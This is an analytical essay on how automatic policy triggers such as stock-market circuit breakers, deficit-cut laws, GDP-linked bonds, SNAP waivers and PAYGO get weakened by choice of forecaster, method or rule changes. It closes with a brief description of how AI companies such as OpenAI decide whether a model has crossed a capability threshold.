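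The lack of halts since March 2020 is also statistically unsurprising. The MWCB Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7% from the previous close at some point, or about 0.27 a year. If such days were independent, the chance of none between March 2020 and early December 2026 would be about 16%. They actually come in clusters, as in 2020, which makes long gaps more likely. But anyone can check this trigger without that calculation, by looking up whether the index fell 7% on a given day and, if it did, whether trading stopped.

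### Why it still works

Public prices make a circuit breaker's failure hard to hide, but they did not prevent one in 1997. Everyone could see the Dow rising and work out how small a percentage drop 250 points had become. Still, the exchanges switched from points to percentages only after years of pressure from the SEC and that embarrassing failure. Since then, the thresholds have kept up with the market without anyone having to remember to adjust them.

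The people who must obey the rule mostly want it, which helps. The working group that recommended making it permanent included BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a statement by the trading firm Optiver, supports the halts of March 2020 and asks for similar coordination outside regular trading hours. These firms lose a little business in a 15-minute halt and could lose far more in a disorderly shutdown. A state government that pays half the cost of extended unemployment benefits has no such reason to want its trigger to fire.

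For years the circuit breaker rules were pilots that, like the broader rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance, would lapse unless renewed. The expiry dates did no damage because the exchanges kept renewing the pilots until the SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022, two days before the last pilot was due to end.

The data services run four circuit-breaker tests a year. Each exchange must join at least two, and the trading firms that matter most to the market must join at least one. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They also found that one data service would have rejected the official closing prices if a halt had ended trading early. They had fixed both problems by the end of March 2020. No 20% halt had ever occurred, so without the test these faults could have gone unnoticed until the first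 one.

The SEC also wanted ongoing reviews of whether the thresholds were still right. In 2021 it delayed the exchanges' proposal for a permanent rule, partly because the proposal included equipment tests but no review of the design. The exchanges then agreed to report to the SEC within six months of any halt and to review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5%. The reviews matter more for a trigger that might fire too rarely, because they cover days without a halt. The 6% fall of April 4, 2025, was large enough to require one.

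The weakest point is probably the calculation of the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices runs it in three separate data centers and compares the results, but in 2022 the SEC noted that no independent organization maintained a backup. The company said it intended to arrange one. Until it does, a trigger for the entire American stock market depends on one private firm's calculations, although anyone with the share prices could check them.

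## Who controls the data behind a trigger

Unlike circuit breakers, many triggers depend on figures that a government produces itself, such as a deficit forecast or a growth rate. The same government may have to pay or cut spending if the trigger fires. It can choose the forecaster or the statistical method, dismiss the official in charge, or fail to collect the data, all of which can influence the figures without anyone publishing a false number.

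### Choosing the forecaster

In December 1985, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law. The federal deficit that year was $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP. The law set a lower deficit target for each year, from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in fiscal 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, the president had to order automatic cuts, half from defense and half from other programs. Senator Phil Gramm, one of the law's three sponsors, later said the cuts were only a threat, meant to "force compromise and action" (Lynch 2011, *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*).

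The metric had to be a forecast, because the cuts came at the start of the fiscal year, when nobody could know the final deficit. In most years the law also allowed a $10 billion margin. If $T$ is the target and $D$ the forecast, both in billions of dollars, the required cut was

$$C = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le T+10,\\ D-T & \text{if } D > T+10. \end{cases}$$

A forecast exactly $10 billion above the target required no cuts, while a slightly higher one required cuts of just over $10 billion.

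The forecasts came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress. The two offices averaged their differences and reported to the Comptroller General, who heads the General Accounting Office (GAO). The Comptroller General could apply independent judgment and tell the president how much to cut. According to GAO's *The General Accounting Office's Review of the OMB/CBO Initial Report*, OMB expected the economy to grow by 3.7% in 1987, CBO expected 3.2% and GAO 2.8%. Faster growth brings in more tax, so the president's office had the forecast most likely to avoid cuts.

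Congressman Mike Synar sued within hours of the law's signing. In July 1986, the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Only Congress could remove the Comptroller General, for reasons as broad as "inefficiency" or "neglect of duty". The Court reasoned that this power gave Congress control over the officer, and that Congress may not carry out the laws it passes. The ruling did not require evidence that Congress had ever threatened a Comptroller General.

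The law's fallback required Congress to vote for the cuts, so they were no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress made them automatic again by having the White House budget office's forecast trigger them. CBO still published its own forecast, but only as advice. Giving CBO the decision would probably have raised the same constitutional problem, since it also answers to Congress. The 1987 act also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years, to fiscal 1993, and raised the deficit targets for the years before then.

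The new arrangement mattered almost at once. On October 15, 1988, the Office of Management and Budget's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) put the deficit at $145.5 billion, half a billion below the $146 billion threshold, so there were no cuts. Four days earlier, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had forecast $151.8 billion, which would have required cuts of $15.8 billion. Most of the gap came from different economic assumptions, chiefly CBO's higher interest rate projections.

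Under the 1985 procedure, the two forecasts would have been averaged, giving about $148.7 billion. The trigger would then have fired and required cuts of $12.7 billion, unless the Comptroller General had departed from the average. The change of forecaster therefore probably kept the trigger from firing that year.

The trigger would probably also have fired under the White House budget office's own earlier assumptions. Between February and the summer, the office updated its economic and technical assumptions, which lowered the forecast by $2.4 billion. New laws and regulations then added $5.2 billion. Without the update, the final figure would have been roughly $147.9 billion. This shows how little optimism the office needed to keep the trigger from firing, though it doesn't prove manipulation, because forecasters are supposed to update their assumptions.

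GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) found that the office had substantially complied with the law, and that a few possible errors had not affected the deficit forecast. The law prescribed some spending assumptions, which added a net $0.8 billion to the forecast, but let the office choose its own interest rate assumptions.

The table compares the forecasts with what happened, in billions of dollars.

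| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Threshold | White House forecast in October | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 146 | 145.5 | 152 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 110 | about 116 | 220.4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 74 | 147.3 | 268.7 |

The actual deficit for 1989 almost matched CBO's forecast. The match slightly overstates CBO's accuracy, because the forecasts followed the law's counting rules and were not meant to predict the final deficit.

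The trigger fired for fiscal 1990. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final OMB Sequester Report to the President and Congress* (1989) called for $16.1 billion of cuts, which Congress soon reduced. GAO calculated in *Budget Issues* (1991) that a forecast equal to the actual deficit would have required $120.4 billion of cuts. Optimistic forecasting explains only part of the gap, because the economy also slowed during the year and the government was paying to rescue failed savings and loan institutions.

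Deficits could also come in below the forecast. In August 1986, the two budget offices jointly forecast a deficit of $163.4 billion for fiscal 1987, and the actual figure was about $150 billion. Most of the difference may have come from a pending tax bill rather than a forecasting error. The Los Angeles Times' *1987 Tax Windfall Could Help Meet Gramm-Rudman Target* reported at the time that the bill was expected to bring in a one-time $11 billion.

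One-time revenue of this kind was a common way to meet the targets. A sale of government assets counted toward them even though it raised no money in later years. Agencies could also delay a payment until after the period the forecast covered. The Los Angeles Times (1989) called the result a "fiscal shell game" that both parties played, and Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, complained that politicians were not using the law as a sword.

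By 1990 the gap was too large for such methods. GAO's *1991 Budget Estimates* shows that the White House's baseline deficit forecast for fiscal 1991 rose from $100.5 billion in January to $293.7 billion in September. Under the deficit law's counting rules, the figure was $147.3 billion, but even that would have required cutting eligible defense programs by 34.7% and other eligible programs by 31.6%. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead negotiated a five-year deficit plan and replaced the fixed targets with limits on annual spending and on new laws that would widen the deficit.

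### Choosing the method

Argentina's growth-linked securities show how a change of statistical method can decide a payment even when the new method is better. In 2005, after a huge default, Argentina asked its creditors to exchange old debt for new bonds worth much less. Some creditors thought its growth forecasts were too gloomy, so it added securities that would pay extra in good years. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms. Holders receive a payment for a given year if

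1. real GDP is above the level listed for that year in a table in the contract;
2. real GDP has grown faster than the table's figures; and
3. total payments remain within a cap of 48% of the securities' face value.

Argentina owes 5% of the amount by which its GDP exceeds the figure in the table. INDEC, the country's statistics institute, measures the GDP and comes under the economy ministry.

Real GDP removes inflation by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year, so the choice of base year affects the growth rate. Suppose a country produces 100 units of food and 100 phones one year, and 100 units of food and 110 phones the next. If a unit of food cost 1 peso and a phone cost 3 in the base year, output rises from 400 pesos to 430, or 7.5%. If a unit of food cost 3 pesos and a phone cost 1, output rises from 400 pesos to 410, or 2.5%.

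Argentina calculated growth using 1993 prices until it switched to 2004 prices for its 2013 figures. The change also updated which goods and services INDEC, the national statistics agency, counted and how it counted them. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% under the old method and 3.10% under the new one.

The switch was overdue. International guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years, and the International Monetary Fund had been pressing Argentina since 2011 because it thought the old method overstated GDP. But the timing helped the government. INDEC published GDP for the first three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices, then in March 2014 published the full year in 2004 prices. Later releases put growth at 2.93%. In December the government announced that it owed nothing because growth was below the 3.22% the table required. The Court of Appeal noted that Argentina would have had to pay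 for 2013 if it had waited another year to switch.

The contract had anticipated new base years, and the dispute was about how to adjust the table for them. Let $B_t$ be the table's GDP figure for year $t$, $O_t$ actual GDP in the old prices and $N_t$ actual GDP in the new ones. The contract multiplied the table's figures by the ratio of new-price to old-price GDP. Argentina wanted to calculate this ratio once, from 2012 data, and apply it to the whole table, which would leave the required growth at 3.22%. The investors wanted to use each year's own ratio. On their reading, the growth test was

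$$\frac{N_t}{N_{t-1}} > \frac{B_t\,(N_t/O_t)}{B_{t-1}\,(N_{t-1}/O_{t-1})},$$

which simplifies to

$$\frac{O_t}{O_{t-1}} > \frac{B_t}{B_{t-1}}.$$

The new prices cancel out, so the test gives the same result as if INDEC had never changed its method. The government therefore cannot avoid a payment by choosing when to make the change.

Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the restructuring for Argentina, also read the contract this way. In 2014, by then out of government, he put the adjusted growth requirement at about 1.38%, well below actual growth of 2.93%. His figure implies that growth measured in the old prices was close to 5%.

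The High Court of Justice ruled for the investors in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023). The award was about €1.33 billion for all holders, plus interest from December 2014, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023). The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2024, mainly because of the contract's wording. It accepted that Argentina's interpretation would also have produced a sensible bargain, but thought investors had good reason not to let the debtor's choice of date affect what they were owed. English law would have stopped Argentina from choosing a date irrationally or for an improper purpose, but not from choosing the cheaper of two reasonable dates. Neither court needed to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith, as the investors had also alleged.

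Keeping the old method protects investors from a switch that suits Argentina, but the measure becomes less accurate over time. The securities run until 2035, and by then GDP in 1993 prices will be a poor measure of Argentina's economy. Argentina's expert constructed a case in which the country would have to pay while GDP in 2004 prices fell by 10%. The court was not persuaded, because the example needed a gap of 13.3 percentage points between growth in 1993 prices and growth in 2004 prices, almost four times the largest gap in data going back to 1950. Smaller gaps could still produce a payment during a mild recession.

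The arrangement also requires INDEC to keep calculating an obsolete series, something no statistical office was known to have done for this purpose. The court held that Argentina had to publish whatever data were needed for the contract. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had suggested such a requirement for growth-linked securities in 2004.

### Dismissing the measurer

In August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a disappointing July jobs report. The bureau publishes the unemployment rate used in the Sahm rule and in the optional trigger for Extended Benefits.

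There is no good evidence that the dismissal changed any unemployment figure. The monthly report combines two surveys. Trump complained about the number of jobs, which comes from a survey of employers. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which the Census Bureau carries out. Changing the rate would require many people to cooperate, some of them in another agency.

But a dismissal can affect the people who produce the data even if no figure changes. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Bowsher v. Synar* that officials depend on whoever can remove them, even if that power is never used. After a president has used it, the next commissioner has more reason to worry about bad news. The public also has reason to doubt good news, even when it is true. If unemployment stays low and a benefit trigger doesn't fire, people who distrust the figures may think someone kept it from firing.

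### Missing data

Two months later, the government shut down from October 1 to November 12, and nobody carried out the October household survey. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) reported that the bureau would publish the October payroll figures with November's. The bureau could not recover October's unemployment rate in the same way, because employers keep payroll records but interviewers in November can't get exactly the answers people would have given in October.

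Wiseman (2025), in *Government cancels October jobs report because it can’t calculate unemployment*, quotes McEntarfer as writing, "No conspiracy here, folks." She explained that the unemployment rate was missing because the field staff had been sent home for over a month. Her explanation is convincing, especially since the president had just fired her and she had more reason than most to suspect interference.

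Even an unintended gap in the data can interfere with a trigger. The optional trigger for Extended Benefits and the Sahm rule both use three-month averages, so the missing October figure affects three readings (August to October, September to November and October to December) unless the rule says what to use instead. The look-back test for Extended Benefits could also require the missing figure in late 2026 and 2027.

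The gap probably didn't affect anyone's extended benefits, because national unemployment was far below the optional trigger's threshold and the main trigger doesn't use the household survey. In a recession, the same gap could have delayed benefits by months.

The November survey was less precise too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* gives a response rate of 64.0%, the lowest on record, against an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. The national unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September. About half of that increase came from comparing November with September instead of with the month before, and the rest came from fewer responses and adjustments for the missing month. The increase of 0.05 points is larger than the 0.03 points by which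 the Sahm rule crossed its threshold in July 2024.

### Is an independent measurer enough?

The obvious remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result do the measuring, and some governments use expert panels for their budget forecasts. This would have helped in 1988, because the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law would have required cuts under the Congressional Budget Office's forecast that it did not require under the White House budget office's.

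But CBO already existed and had published its forecast. The law gave that forecast no effect. Independence is also relative. The Comptroller General was independent of the president but not of Congress, and in 2025 the household survey stopped because its funding stopped, although no one had changed the statisticians' methods.

Even when an independent body has full authority over the data, whoever sets the trigger can still change the rule. After Congress narrowed the count of unemployment claimants in 1981, state agencies could follow the new rule exactly and still end benefits too soon.

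The deficit law allows a rough comparison of the two problems. For fiscal 1989, replacing the White House forecast with CBO's would have produced $15.8 billion of cuts. Keeping the White House forecast but restoring the 1985 target of $72 billion would have produced cuts of $73.5 billion. By this measure, the revision of the target did more than four times as much to weaken the trigger as the choice of forecaster. (Congress and the president might have behaved differently under the old target, but they would hardly have found $73.5 billion without a fight.)

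Independent data make it harder to weaken a trigger quietly. If the people who set it can't get a convenient number, they have to change the rule in public, where opponents can object. AI companies that test their own models and write their own thresholds can either get a convenient number or change the rule.

Argentina's securities had the opposite arrangement. The government that owed the money also measured the data, but it couldn't rewrite the contract alone, and investors could sue in a foreign court. These protections were enough to defeat a change of method that suited the government. They would have been less useful against false figures, since the courts ruled on what the contract meant and left the accusation of bad faith undecided. Enforcement was also slow. The Court of Appeal ruled on the payment for 2013 nine and a half years after Argentina refused to make it.

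## Raising thresholds and cancelling consequences in budget law

In July 2025, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that affected two triggers. States had been able to suspend a time limit on food aid where jobs were scarce, but the law limited most states to doing so only where unemployment was above 10%. The law also cost enough to trigger the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, which would have cut other spending to offset the cost. Congress cancelled those cuts in November.

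The food-aid change was a revision, because it altered the text of the rule. A revision stays in force until Congress alters the text again, so it can keep a trigger from firing for years. Cancelling the cuts was an override, which left the text of the 2010 act unchanged. OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) shows the act's count of new costs back at zero in June, but Congress has to repeat an override every time the trigger comes due.

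### Waivers of the food-aid time limit

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, helps poor households buy food. A 1996 welfare law limited adults without disabilities or dependent children to three months of benefits in any three years, unless they worked or trained for about 20 hours a week. Looking for a job generally doesn't count toward those hours. Because the limit would be harsh where there was no work, Congress let the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) waive it in areas with unemployment above 10% or too few jobs.

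USDA had to decide what "too few jobs" meant. According to Burkhauser, Corinth and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage, Counter-cyclicality and Targeting of Work Requirement Waivers*, an area could qualify if

- its unemployment rate over 24 months was at least 20% above the national rate;
- its state qualified for Extended Benefits;
- the Labor Department listed it as a labor surplus area, which required a similar gap and at least 6% unemployment; or
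- the state had other evidence, such as a low and falling employment rate or an academic study that found a lack of jobs.

The first test requires an area's unemployment rate to be at least 20% above the national rate. If national unemployment is 3.5%, an area needs 4.2%, and if it is 8%, an area needs 9.6%. Once the national rate passes about 8.3%, this test is harder to meet than a flat 10% threshold. It therefore made the most difference when national unemployment was low, while in the last two recessions most areas qualified through Extended Benefits.

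The waiver was never fully automatic, because a state had to ask for it. Cronin (2024), writing for the conservative Manhattan Institute, complained that states run by Democrats used waivers freely while some Republican states did not use them even in places that lacked jobs.

Since July 2025, an area has needed an average unemployment rate above 10% over three months, 12 months or a season to qualify for a waiver of the SNAP time limit. Alaska and Hawaii can also use a threshold of 1.5 times the national rate. USDA's memo to the states, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), describes this threshold as "150 percent above" the national average, which would literally be two and a half times the average. The law made waivers harder to get while also extending the time limit to people aged 55 to 64, parents whose youngest child is 14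 or older, veterans and homeless people.

### Running both rules on past recessions

Burkhauser and colleagues, most of whom work at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, applied the old criteria to every month from 1997 to 2023. They assumed that states would combine neighboring counties to cover as many people as possible. *House Republican Proposal Would Kick More People Off SNAP During Recessions*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, applied the 10% test to the last three recessions and their aftermath.

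| Recession | Old criteria: share of population in eligible areas | 10% test, 12-month average: share of counties ever eligible | 10% test, three-month average: share of counties ever eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | At least 42% | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| 2007–2009 | 100% from July 2008 until 2013 | 42.1% | 54.8% |
| 2020 | Virtually 100% | 10.7% | 52.7% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the first counts people and the others count counties, however small. The last two also include every county that passed the test at any point, even years after the recession began.

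*SNAP cuts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2025) calculates when each county would have met the three-month test after the Great Recession began in December 2007. After a year, 248 counties with 13.3 million people, about 4% of the population, would have met it. By then, everyone lived in an area that was eligible under the old criteria. By the end of 2009, 1,402 counties would have met the new test, but another 1,338 never would have. The share of counties with unemployment above 10% at the same time never reached 40%.

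The practical difference would have been smaller, because states didn't use every waiver they could get. Waivers covered 34% of the population in May 2008 and 59% in February 2009. Congress then suspended the time limit nationwide from April 2009 to September 2010, and again from April 2020 to June 2023. If it did the same in the next recession, the 10% test would hardly matter, but people who lost their jobs would depend on Congress passing a law in time, which a trigger is supposed to make unnecessary.

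The new rule has already had a large effect outside a recession. USDA's *Status of State Able-Bodied Adult without Dependents (ABAWD) Time Limit Waivers* (2025) listed six states and territories with waivers for their whole area on July 1, 2025, and 24 with waivers for part of it. By March 1, 2026, USDA's list of the same name (2026) had no whole-area waivers and 14 partial ones. The change took a few months partly because of a lawsuit. USDA tried to end the old waivers in early November, but a federal court kept New York State's waiver in force until the end of February, according to NYC HRA (2025), New York City's welfare agency.

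California's waiver shrank from the whole state to seven of its 58 counties, according to USDA's *California Request to Waive Able-Bodied Adults Without Dependents Time Limit* (2026). Three counties qualified on a 12-month average, including Imperial County, where unemployment was 18.7%. The other four qualified on three-month averages of 10.1% or 10.2%. Monterey used January to March and Merced used May to July, so a state can still improve its chances by choosing which three months to use.

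Imperial County's unemployment rate was even higher in 2019, at 20.7%, when the national economy was booming. Places that meet a high fixed threshold are mostly like this, with high unemployment year after year. Under the revision, a county that goes from 4% to 9% in a sudden slump no longer qualifies, though its residents have lost far more jobs.

### Was the old rule too loose?

The old criteria did need tightening. In 2018, California combined 55 of its counties into one area with an average unemployment rate of 5.9%, just meeting the test of 20% above the national rate of 4.9%. The following year, its waiver included Napa County, where unemployment was 2.9%. *Reforming Work Requirement Waivers in SNAP* (Burkhauser, Corinth and colleagues, 2025) applies the old criteria to December 2023 and finds 1,191 eligible counties with an average unemployment rate of 4.4%. Bauer and Schanzenbach,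 who want the old criteria back, concede that the 20% test partly moved in the wrong direction over the business cycle.

USDA had tried a milder revision in 2019. It would have dropped the link to Extended Benefits, stopped states from combining counties as they liked, and required at least 6% unemployment under the 20% test. Only 190 counties would have qualified in December 2023. In the replay, eligibility under nearly the same rules still rose by 33 percentage points around the Great Recession, so this version would have removed many false alarms and kept some of the response. A federal court struck the rule down in 2020, partly because it found some of the changes "arbitrary and capricious". That standard applies to agencies, not Congress, so Congress didn't have to justify the number when it made a much harsher change five years later.

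The 10% test was already in the 1996 law, and Congress removed the alternative to it. It's hard to see an economic reason for stopping at 10%, since the same 2025 law set a lower threshold for exceptions to its new work requirement for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. States can seek those exceptions where unemployment is at least 8% or 1.5 times the national rate. About 7% of counties would meet the Medicaid test on a 12-month average, according to KFF's *A Look at the Potential Impact of the High Unemployment Hardship Exception*. The Center for American Progress found that only 10 counties, or about 0.3%, would have qualified for a food-aid waiver in the spring of 2025. Bauer and Schanzenbach suspect that the two thresholds differ because separate committees wrote them, each with its own savings target.

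Restoring the old criteria would take another law. In September, the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) was asking Congress to restore them through the farm bill.

### How Pay-As-You-Go works

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, or PAYGO, is meant to make Congress offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. The trigger in Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, the 1985 deficit law, used a forecast of the whole deficit. PAYGO's trigger counts only the estimated cost of new laws, so a recession can't set it off.

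The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) explains the procedure. OMB, the White House budget office, keeps two running totals, called scorecards. On one it enters the average yearly cost of new laws over five years, and on the other the average over ten. If $A_5$ and $A_{10}$ are the balances for the coming budget year, with costs as positive numbers, the required cut is

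$$C = \max(A_5,\,A_{10},\,0).$$

If the laws passed in one session add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the scorecards show $2 billion and $4 billion a year. The president must then order $4 billion of cuts shortly after the session ends. The cuts fall on programs that run without a yearly vote, such as farm supports. Many of these programs are exempt, and Medicare can lose at most 4%.

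No president has ever ordered a PAYGO cut. Congress often writes into an expensive law that some or all of its cost won't go on the scorecards. Between 2010 and 2025, 82 laws either did this or used exemptions in the original act. Congress has also postponed cuts. The American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law of 2021, cost about $2 trillion. *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, reports that Congress entered this cost on the scorecards, delayed the consequences and finally erased them. Lynch (2026) adds that in December 2022 Congress moved everything due in 2023 and 2024 to 2025, and that two years later it set both scorecards to zero.

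Five laws have erased balances in this way. The table shows the totals for all the years on each scorecard, in billions of dollars.

| Year of the erasing law | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −1.7 | −55.2 |
| 2019 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 19.5 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 2,208.6 | 2,415.6 |
| 2025 | 2,645.6 | 4,440.2 |

The first of these laws erased savings, not costs. The sums erased were small until 2024 because Congress had kept the most expensive laws off the scorecards from the start. Since 2010, Congress has removed $17.1 trillion from the ten-year scorecard through exclusions and erasures combined.

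### The bill for the 2025 law

OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) estimated that the year's laws would cost an average of $529 billion a year over five years and $444 billion a year over ten. The president would therefore have had to order $529 billion of cuts for fiscal 2026. Nearly all of the cost came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

The act couldn't easily exempt itself from PAYGO because Congress had used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but restricts what the bill may contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that an exemption might break those restrictions. Congress instead used the November law that ended the government shutdown, adding a clause that set every PAYGO balance to zero on the day the session closed. A member who wanted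 to keep the cuts would have had to vote against reopening the government.

The full cuts were impossible anyway. CRFB's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that the order would have reached at most $200 billion of spending, less than 40% of what the formula required.

The administration also disputed that the law cost anything. Much of it extended tax cuts from 2017 that were about to expire. Lynch reports that the law adds $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with letting those cuts expire, but saves $366 billion compared with a baseline that assumes they continue. OMB estimated that the law would save $1.4 trillion, but PAYGO required it to use the baseline in which the tax cuts expire. If Congress had changed the baseline instead of erasing the balance, the law would have caused no debit. That revision would have been harder for the public to spot than a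 clause that sets the total to zero.

Exclusions are difficult to classify as either revisions or overrides. The 2017 tax cuts cost about $1.5 trillion over ten years, and Congress kept that cost off the scorecards through a separate law. No debit appeared, so there was nothing to cancel. Strictly speaking, Congress had changed what the metric counted, which is a revision. But the change applied to one law only, and the next expensive law needed an exclusion of its own. For anyone who wants to know whether the trigger is still in working order, an exclusion is closer to an override made in advance. (Even the erasures come slightly early, because OMB takes its final reading after the session has ended. The Congressional Research Service can therefore write that the conditions for a cut have never been met.)

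### The Medicare warning and the EU's fines

A 2003 Medicare law contains a trigger that only prompts a debate. Each year, the program's trustees estimate the share of its cost that will be covered by general tax revenue rather than by payroll taxes, premiums and other dedicated income. If they project in two consecutive reports that this share will exceed 45% within seven years, they issue a funding warning. The president is then supposed to propose a remedy, and Congress is supposed to consider it under accelerated procedures.

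The trustees issued the first warning in 2007, and President George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal the next February. In July 2008 the House switched off its accelerated procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next one. It didn't need a law to do this because each chamber controls its own rules. White House officials under both parties have also treated the president's duty to propose a bill as advisory. The trustees have issued many warnings since, but Congress has never passed a law in response. The metric has faults, since general revenue pays for most of Medicare's coverage of doctors and drugs by design, and the share rises whenever that coverage grows faster than hospital care. Even so, Congress left the 45% threshold unchanged.

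European Union governments are supposed to keep their deficits within 3% of GDP, and those that use the euro can be fined if they persistently fail to. During the euro's first 25 years, the EU fined none of them for the deficit itself. In November 2003, finance ministers suspended the deficit procedure against France and Germany. The EU's highest court annulled that decision, but governments loosened the rules in 2005.

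After the debt crisis, a 2011 reform made it harder for ministers to block a fine. Its first serious test came in 2016, with Spain and Portugal. The ministers agreed that neither country had done enough to reduce its deficit, then set both fines at zero on the European Commission's recommendation. This was an especially clear override because the ministers had first confirmed that the condition for a fine was met. They had a stake in the result, since any of their own countries might be fined next.

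The EU has collected fines from Spain (about €19 million in 2015) and Austria (about €30 million in 2018) because regional authorities had misreported their finances.

### Should a legislature be able to overrule its own formula?

In December 2021, when cuts triggered by the American Rescue Plan were about to take effect, House Budget Committee Democrats (2021) called on Congress to stop "painful and indiscriminate cuts" to Medicare, farm supports and other programs, noting that both parties had long blocked such cuts. They have a good democratic argument. An elected Congress had decided to borrow for pandemic relief, and a 2010 formula would have recovered part of the money by cutting payments to farmers and hospitals that had no part in the decision. Voters cannot remove a formula as they can a legislator who makes a bad choice. Overrides can also help people a rule has missed, as when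 Congress suspended the food-aid time limit in two recessions.

The argument is strongest in an emergency, but PAYGO already allows for those. Congress can label a cost an emergency, which keeps it off the scorecards. Costs with that label make up only about $2 trillion of the $17.1 trillion. The true share is higher, because some pandemic relief, including the American Rescue Plan, passed without the label. But the tax laws of 2012 and 2017 account for $5.4 trillion, and most of the $4.4 trillion that Congress erased in 2025 came from another tax law. Congress was entitled to borrow for all of these, but it had passed PAYGO to make such borrowing harder.

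Critics object that a threat Congress always cancels can't change anyone's behavior. Suppose legislators gain $G$ from passing a law without paying for it, and lose $L$ if the automatic cuts happen, which has probability $p$. The threat deters them only if

$$pL > G.$$

Harsher cuts raise the loss $L$ if they take effect, but they also make Congress more likely to step in, which lowers the probability $p$ that they will. Threatening a cut of $529 billion may therefore deter less than threatening one of $20 billion that legislators could imagine letting through. The EU seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Its 2024 reform replaced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP with instalments of up to 0.05% every six months.

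The best American evidence that such a rule can restrain spending comes from an earlier PAYGO law, which Congress passed in 1990. The budget went from a large deficit to a surplus by 1998, and for most of that time Congress generally paid for its new laws. Much of the improvement came from a booming economy and two tax increases. The threat of automatic cuts was also more believable then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Techniques for Preventing a Budget Sequester* counts five rounds triggered under various budget rules between fiscal 1986 and 2002, although Congress later reduced or cancelled some of them. Support for the rule faded once there was a surplus to spend, and Congress ended it in December 2002 by setting the remaining balances to zero, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Statutory PAYGO Process for Budget Enforcement*.

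Today's PAYGO may still have some effect on routine legislation. The ten-year balance that Congress erased in 2018 showed a saving of $55 billion, which suggests that lawmakers had been offsetting the cost of the smaller laws that stayed on the scorecards. But this is weak evidence, because the House and Senate have similar rules of their own and Congress had already excluded the laws most likely to worsen the balance.

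The European evidence is somewhat better. In 2018, the IMF economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that EU deficits had bunched around 3% of GDP, with fewer very large deficits but also fewer surpluses than one would otherwise expect. Governments appear to have responded to the threshold even though none had paid a fine for crossing it. Voters, lenders and other governments could see which countries were above 3%, and that may have put more pressure on finance ministers than the threat of fines did.

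## How AI companies decide a model has crossed a capability threshold

Disputes over AI triggers usually start with whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. In Spain's case, EU finance ministers had already agreed that the country had done too little about its deficit when they set its fine at zero in 2016. A capability threshold describes something a model could help a person do, such as making a biological weapon, and nobody can test that by letting someone try. Companies instead run capability evaluations, which mostly test related but less dangerous skills, and their staff then judge what the scores mean.

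### From wording to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of danger it covers. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

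- find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened means specially protected); or
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a given capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the results. It can accept them or ask for more evidence, such as more intensive testing by experts. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

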